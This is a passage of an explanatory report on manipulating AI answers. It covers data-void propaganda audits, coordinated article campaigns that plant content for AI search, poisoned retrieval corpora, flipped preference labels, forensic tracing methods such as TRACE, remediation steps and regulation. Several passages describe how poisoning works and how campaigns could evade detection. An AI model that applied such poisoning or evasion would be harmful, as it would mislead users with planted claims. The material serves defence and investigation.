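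None of these audits can show whether the network has changed what models learn in training. The chatbots could search the web, so a citation shows only that a page was retrieved. To measure an effect on training, an auditor would have to compare models trained with and without the network's pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's domains from the training data as a precaution, but does not measure what difference this made.

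### Evidence from 2026

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about data voids, in this case claims found on Kremlin-aligned sites and nowhere in mainstream coverage. One was that a Ukrainian village had been captured, which GDI says had not happened. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

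Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%, or 28% and 48% of the answers that repeated the claim. Claude often added that it had found no independent confirmation. The models were also inconsistent. When asked about the village eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from finding no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact.

GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result fits a network that mostly republishes other people's material, because excluding its sites leaves the same claims available from the original sources and other copies.

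Other 2026 audits found lower rates on broader questions. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries, although the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. The think tank Demos tested claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or strengthened those claims, and 52% rebutted them.

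The language of the question can also matter. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit by Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, that used seven questions in each language. DeepSeek supported Russian propaganda in two of its answers in Russian (29%) and in none in English or Ukrainian. The difference could come from planted pages, the ordinary mix of Russian-language sources or the model's training, and testing answers alone can't distinguish between these causes.

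### Drawing the graph without links

Investigators of link farms could start with the links between pages. Articles in a paid campaign may not link to one another, so investigators have to connect accounts based on details that unrelated accounts rarely share.

A connection between two accounts is stronger evidence of coordination when it is rare. Two accounts picked at random will both mention a brand 25% of the time if half of all accounts mention it, but only 0.0025% of the time if one account in 200 does. This is why GEOHunter drops famous names before it searches.

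Comparing many accounts also produces false connections. The 1,985 accounts form almost two million pairs, so a test that wrongly links 5% of unrelated pairs could produce about 98,000 false connections, and one that errs once in a million could produce about two. Busy accounts also connect clients that have nothing else in common. Of 199 pairs of niche clients that shared at least five accounts, Tang and colleagues found only 34 that shared more accounts than their volume of posts would predict. An investigator who treats every connection as proof of common ownership will mistake separate agencies for one operation.

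Websites can also be connected through their IP addresses and sources. Bloomberg confirmed 42 sites from the Social Design Agency documents, and nearly all of them used one Russian IP address. A shared address is only a lead, because hosting companies often give unrelated customers the same one. Shared obscure sources are stronger evidence. NDR found that 80% of the sources on the Pravda network's German site were Telegram channels, some with very odd names. A dashboard described on DFRLab's *the pravda network* tracks the sources the network cites most and its surges in posting by country.

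Ordinary links still matter. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites on Wikipedia. Wikipedia would probably be a trusted site in any system like TrustRank, so those links could pass trust to the network, much as spam comments on good sites' message boards once did for spammers.

Campaigns can adapt to these methods, as link farms did by becoming less regular. One Bilibili account placed 915 articles for 44 clients. Giving each client its own account would remove the most obvious signal, and at 30 cents per phone check the 44 accounts would cost about $13. A language model can reword the titles. Spreading the posts over several weeks would remove the same-day bursts, though it would slow a campaign tied to a product launch. Investigators can make evasion more laborious by checking several signals together. Nobody has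 tested GEOHunter against accounts that were trying to avoid it.

An account's age is weak protection against manipulation. The researchers found 250 Bilibili accounts that were already years old when they first posted, in 2024 or later, and 69 others that resumed posting after at least a year of silence.

### How innocent accounts look coordinated

Independent people can trigger the same-day signal by accident. If 20 fans of a bicycle brand each post about it once, on random days over two months, the chance that at least two others post within a day of a given fan is about 25%. With 100 fans, it is 96%. The signal is therefore useful for obscure clients but not for widely discussed brands.

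A test that randomly shifts the accounts' posting dates can show that they post together more often than chance would predict, but a shared event can cause that as easily as a shared employer. Reviewers publish when a phone goes on sale, and heater shops post in November. An investigator can compare the suspected accounts with others that write about the same category. If all of them post more in the same week, a shared event is the likelier explanation.

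News agencies are harder to tell apart from a campaign. Dozens of newspapers may run an agency story under the same headline within minutes, which triggers both the copied-title and same-day signals, so requiring two signals doesn't help. GEOHunter's rule accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content, and Tang and colleagues had to set them aside. Their core group also leaves out 345 accounts that mainly published car makers' press releases. Even two accounts that copy each other within minutes may belong to one honest company posting its own articles on two platforms.

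Before acting on any of these signals, an operator should run the method on groups it knows to be honest, such as newspapers that share an agency or a fan forum in the week of a product launch. This would show what share of honest groups the method wrongly flags, which the GEOHunter test could not establish because it included only seven ordinary accounts.

The operator also has to decide what to conclude from a flag. An AI search tool can count twenty newspapers that run the same news agency story as a single source without accusing any of them. To call the accounts a paid campaign, the operator needs evidence beyond coordination, such as an article it bought itself, instructions left in the text, or a record of who paid.

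## Responding to confirmed manipulation, and which search remedies carry over

An operator with proof that planted material changed answers should save the evidence, trace the answers to their sources, remove or discount those sources, check whether they reached the training data, repair the model if they did, and tell users, in that order. The order matters because some steps destroy what later ones need. Deleting a planted page first, for example, can remove the text that investigators would have to look for in the training data. If a wrong answer could injure somebody, the operator can block answers on that subject in the meantime.

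### Saving the evidence

The operator should save the question, the answer, the model version, its standing instructions and every retrieved text as the model received it, including texts the answer didn't cite. If the manipulation came through ratings, the operator should instead save the ratings with their accounts and times, plus copies of the reward model and the language model from before and after they trained on those ratings.

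AI search tools often change their sources from run to run, so the operator should save several runs of the same question. If a planted page reaches the model in 30% of runs, ten runs have a 97% chance of catching it. If it reaches the model in only 10%, the operator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance.

It is safer to finish this step before accusing anyone. The Chinese bicycle campaign changed the format of its articles within days, and a campaign that expects an investigation may also delete its pages.

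### Tracing an answer to its documents

The simplest method is to remove each retrieved document in turn and ask the question again. This can fail when several planted documents are each enough to produce the false answer, because removing any one of them changes nothing. The operator should also give the model each document alone. For ten documents, the two tests take 20 runs, or 100 if the operator repeats each run five times to allow for ordinary variation in the answers.

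Researchers have automated parts of this work. RAGForensics, a 2025 method, uses a language model to check documents against an answer that someone already doubts. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which doesn't need a suspect answer. It measures how strongly each token in a document affects the chance that the model will produce the set phrase "Yes, the answer is:".

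influence(x_i) = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x) ‖

The gradient ∇ measures how quickly that chance would change if the numbers representing the token changed slightly. TRACE picks the five most influential tokens in each document, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. A phrase becomes a suspect if it appears in enough of the retrieved documents. TRACE then repeats the calculation with the suspect phrase in place of y, and raises an alert if the same influential tokens again recur across documents.

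Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on Zou and colleagues' attack and question sets, with five planted texts and five retrieved documents per question. With balanced settings, TRACE flagged 88% of the poisoned document sets and 13% of the clean ones. In 81% of the poisoned cases, its output included a word from the attacker's false answer, which an investigator could then search for in the rest of the corpus. Stricter settings cut false alarms to 8%.

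The table compares the two methods with TRACE at its most sensitive setting. Each range covers three question sets.

| Model | Poisoned sets flagged by TRACE | Poisoned sets flagged by RAGForensics | Seconds per question, TRACE | Seconds per question, RAGForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95–99% | 92–96% | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 96–99% | 86–99% | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 98–100% | 85–93% | 1.1 | 5.9 |

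These detection rates overstate how well the methods work. Chen and colleagues ran their own version of RAGForensics on small models, and their comparison leaves out false alarms. Even at its most sensitive setting, TRACE raises an alert only if a phrase appears in at least three documents, so a single planted document can't trigger one by itself, although one is often enough to change an answer. Honest documents also repeat one another, and TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of tests on 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the right answer.

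TRACE is therefore more useful for investigating suspect answers than for screening every question. If 1% of 10,000 daily questions retrieve poisoned sets, the balanced setting would catch 88 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 1,300 others, so only 6% of the alerts would be real. If an investigator instead has 100 doubtful answers and half come from poisoned sets, about 87% of the alerts would be real.

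### Removing the material and repairing the model

How an operator handles a document should depend on the evidence about it. Deletion is appropriate if the evidence shows that someone planted a false page. If it shows only that several accounts publish together, the operator can keep their pages and count them as one source.

The operator should search for copies by their text rather than their web address. The operator should then ask the original question many times, in several wordings, to check whether the answer has changed, because blocking sites left the answers about the same in GDI's test. If few sources cover the subject, the operator may also need to add an accurate page or have the system tell users that it has no reliable source.

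A model can't have learned from a page that first appeared after its last training data was collected. If the page is older, the operator can search the training records for the saved text and ask the model the question with search switched off. If the current model repeats the false claim in 24 of 200 answers and an older version does so in 6 of 200, the difference is unlikely to be chance, though the model may have learned the claim from other pages. This test won't find a backdoor unless the investigator knows the trigger. A company that rents its model from a developer can run the test but has to ask the developer to search the training records.

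If the problem is false preference labels, the operator should repair the reward model first, because that takes far less computing than retraining the language model. Deleting flipped labels only partly repairs the data, because each flip also removed an honest label. In the earlier worked example, deleting the 201 flipped labels leaves a split of 499 to 300, a gap of 0.51 compared with 0.85 for the honest labels. Vetted raters would have to relabel those pairs to restore the gap. If the attacker added new pairs instead, deleting them is enough.

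The operator can then score a sample of the language model's training answers with both the old and the repaired reward models. If the scores hardly differ, the false labels probably had little effect on the language model, and retraining it may not be worthwhile. If they differ on the affected subject, the most reliable repair is to restore the language model to its state before it trained on the bad scores and repeat the later training. Training the current model further with the repaired scores takes less work, and may be enough for something minor like a preference for one brand. Further training is a poor choice for removing a backdoor, since the harmful command that Hu and colleagues planted survived clean training.

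### Telling users

Records of past answers let the operator find the people who received an affected one. If the subject is medical or financial, the operator should write to these people before the repair is finished. They need to know which subject and dates were affected, what the correct information is, and whether the system might still give the wrong answer.

A public notice can end up in AI answers, as may have happened with the BBC article on the hot dog claim. The notice should therefore state the correct fact first, and should not repeat the false claim in a sentence that would mislead someone who read only that sentence.

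### Where links and AI systems differ

The steps described so far repair one incident. To deter future manipulation, an operator might copy the measures search engines used against link spam, but four differences affect how well they would work here.

First, an AI tool gives one answer. People who keep reading can still find a page that a search engine moves from second place to twelfth, but they won't see a product that drops out of an AI answer. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this concentrates influence, because a small change in what a system retrieves can redirect many users, who have little chance to contest it.

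Outsiders could uncover the Chinese article network because links and articles are public. Ratings in a chat product are private, so journalists and rivals can't inspect them. This also hinders attackers, who can't easily tell whether their ratings counted.

A search engine can ignore a bought link and still rank the page it points to on its merits. A planted article is harder to ignore because it is both the signal and the content. The operator has to leave it out or give it less weight, and the attacker can easily replace it with another written by a language model.

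Finally, training on false labels changes a model's weights, and the effect lasts until somebody repairs the model. By contrast, a search engine can cancel the benefit of bought links by recalculating its ranking, and Google warns site owners that they can't regain a benefit lost this way.

| Search remedy | For reward models | For retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted seeds | Carries over. Vetted raters can label a test set, and the operator chooses them. Subjects outside the set stay unprotected. | Carries over where official or expert publishers exist. Fails when a trusted site republishes paid articles, and leaves out first-hand accounts. |
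| Ignoring bought signals | Carries over before training, when the operator can drop suspect labels. Afterwards the model needs repair. | Partly carries over. The operator can count one publisher's articles as one source, but replacements cost almost nothing. |
| Penalizing the beneficiary | Mostly fails. A false rating seldom shows who gains from it, except on a public ranking of models. | Mostly fails. Anyone can publish praise for a rival, and a penalized company disappears from the answer. |
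| Delaying new sources | Carries over well. Labels already wait for a training run, so a few more weeks cost little. | Partly carries over. Suits settled subjects, but hides recalls and news. Campaigns can also use old accounts. |
| Legal action | Possible against hired raters, who have contracts. Hard against anonymous users. | Possible against sellers and agencies that investigators can identify. Political campaigns may have no shop or payment to trace. |

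Google's site reputation policy covers trusted sites that host other people's material. Google's reviewers consider whether the material matches the rest of the site in design and quality, whether somebody takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. An AI search operator could use similar questions to decide whether to treat an article on a news portal as the portal's own reporting. However, the policy doesn't cover wire services and press release sites, and some of the portals that copy paid articles may resemble them.

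### How penalties let rivals frame a competitor

If an operator drops a company from answers whenever it finds planted articles praising that company, a rival can get the company dropped by publishing such articles. The rival might not need many. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that just over ten generated articles were enough to promote the invented product in the Chinese television demonstration. The rival's articles could also be clumsy, because the rival would want the operator to find them. A public ranking of models has the same problem, because a developer could cast obviously dishonest votes for a competitor's model.

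Ignoring planted material is much safer than punishing the company it praises, because a company that was framed loses only a benefit it never earned. A penalty should require evidence that the company commissioned the campaign, such as a payment record. Even then, the company may not have known how the agency it hired distributed the articles. The operator should show the company the evidence and let it disown the material, much as Google's 2012 tool let site owners disown links.

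### Google's rule on AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google expanded the opening definition in its spam policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", alongside attempts to make content rank highly. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change adds no new rules but clarifies that the existing ones apply to the AI summaries above search results and to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

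Several of those rules fit the campaigns described earlier. One covers "scaled content abuse", which is producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, including by creating several sites to hide the scale. Others cover hidden text, links bought for ranking and spam posts on forums. Google can lower a site's ranking or remove the site from results, automatically or after a person reviews it, and the owner can ask Google to reconsider. The policy doesn't list cases, so it doesn't show how often Google has acted over AI answers.

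The rule also covers only Google Search, so it gives Google no way to correct an answer from another company's assistant, and it doesn't address ratings or training data. Lower rankings do little to deter a campaign that posts on other people's sites and can abandon its accounts. According to India TV, OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe their measures against spam when the BBC asked.

### China's 2026 campaign

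The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, launched a four-month campaign against misuse of AI on 30 April 2026. Xinhua's short English announcement, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), doesn't mention GEO. But the full notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists AI data poisoning among seven problems for the first stage. Its examples include tampering with training data, forging authoritative data, malicious marketing through GEO, and selling tutorials and tools for poisoning.

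The campaign covers far more of the signals in this field than Google's policy does. The regulator also faults AI services that fail to cross-check the sources they cite, warn users of risks or mark reference links. Open-source communities must audit uploaded datasets and promptly deal with dangerous ones, which could include poisoned preference datasets. The second stage targets bulk registration and illegal trading of accounts, as well as software that fakes traffic and controls reviews.

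The regulator opened a channel for public reports in June and announced first-phase results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek. All five develop AI models, so the list is better evidence of pressure on AI services than of action against the agencies that plant articles. The network that Tang and colleagues followed was still publishing in September.

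The notice doesn't specify how much cross-checking is enough, and a time-limited campaign has little effect on operators outside China. Still, the notice's requirement that services mark their sources is reasonable for any operator, because a user who can see the source has some chance of noticing that a seller wrote it.

### Advertising disclosure and fake reviews

Advertising law usually applies to whoever publishes or pays for a promotion, whether people or machines read it. Besides China's labelling requirement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to disclose unexpected connections, such as payments, that could affect how much readers trust an endorsement. EU consumer law bans companies from paying for editorial coverage that promotes a product unless they make the payment clear.

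The FTC also has a rule, in force since October 2024, that bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones, from people who don't exist or never used the product. Businesses may not pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. They also may not buy fake followers or likes to misrepresent their influence for commercial purposes. Knowing violations can lead to civil penalties. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

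This rule probably covers forum comments from invented satisfied customers, so it could apply to many of the planted product recommendations that AI tools pick up. It fits other kinds of manipulation badly, because a private thumbs-up in a chat product isn't a published review and a false political claim isn't commercial. A company that ranks its own product first on its own website isn't posing as a customer, though general law against deceptive advertising may apply. The rule also doesn't require an AI service to check whether the reviews it summarizes are real.

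Disclosure can fail even when everyone obeys the law. If an agency labels an article as advertising and an AI tool repeats the article's recommendation without the label, the publisher has complied, but the user doesn't know that somebody paid for the advice. Wen and colleagues therefore call for disclosure in the answer itself. An operator can do part of this by keeping advertising labels attached to text when splitting and retrieving pages, though this doesn't help with articles that hide the payment.

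### The case against strict enforcement

Strict enforcement could hurt small firms more than large ones. Assistants tend to name well-known brands, while a small firm may depend on a few well-written pages to appear at all. Adding references helped low-ranked pages most in the original GEO experiment. A small firm may also have nobody to handle an appeal, and it may not notice a wrongful penalty because an AI answer doesn't show which pages the system left out.

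Much optimization is also legitimate. On the day Google changed its spam policy, it published a guide to making pages suitable for its AI features, with advice on original content, local information and images (Google, 2026). Wen and colleagues say that GEO isn't inherently harmful. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes judging GEO by truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality, using existing Chinese rules on false advertising, ad labelling and unfair competition. Unlike a court, an AI operator usually can't demand contracts and invoices to apply these tests.

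Another objection is that enforcement gives someone power over what counts as a good source. Google's site reputation policy demoted some news publishers, and the European Commission's investigation of it exposed Google to a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, from 30 August, penalties under the policy would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead rank the affected section separately from the rest of the site in those countries, and eligible owners can take disputes to mediation.

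A Commission spokesman told Reuters that the policy had "unfairly penalised publishers". ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) takes the opposite view, and Google says overly broad regulation could stop it from dealing with real manipulation. The separate ranking looks like a sensible compromise because it can remove the advantage third-party pages gain from a trusted site without punishing the publisher, though Google says the section doesn't lose that advantage immediately.

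The Chinese campaign carries a greater risk of political misuse. The notice that targets GEO marketing also covers models with "deviations in value orientation" and content that distorts classic works. In a notice published in Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, China's Ministry of State Security describes data poisoning as a threat to political security. Authorities that can order AI services to remove poisoned sources could use the same power against accurate reports that embarrass them.

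These objections are strongest against bans and penalties, and much weaker against measures that do little harm when applied by mistake. An operator that mistakenly treats two independent reviewers as one source halves each reviewer's vote, while one that mistakenly bans a reviewer removes that person's evidence from every answer. Bans therefore need stronger evidence, a stated reason and a way to appeal. If the operator also published how many appeals it receives and how many succeed, outsiders would have a rough idea of its error rate, which they can't work out from the answers.
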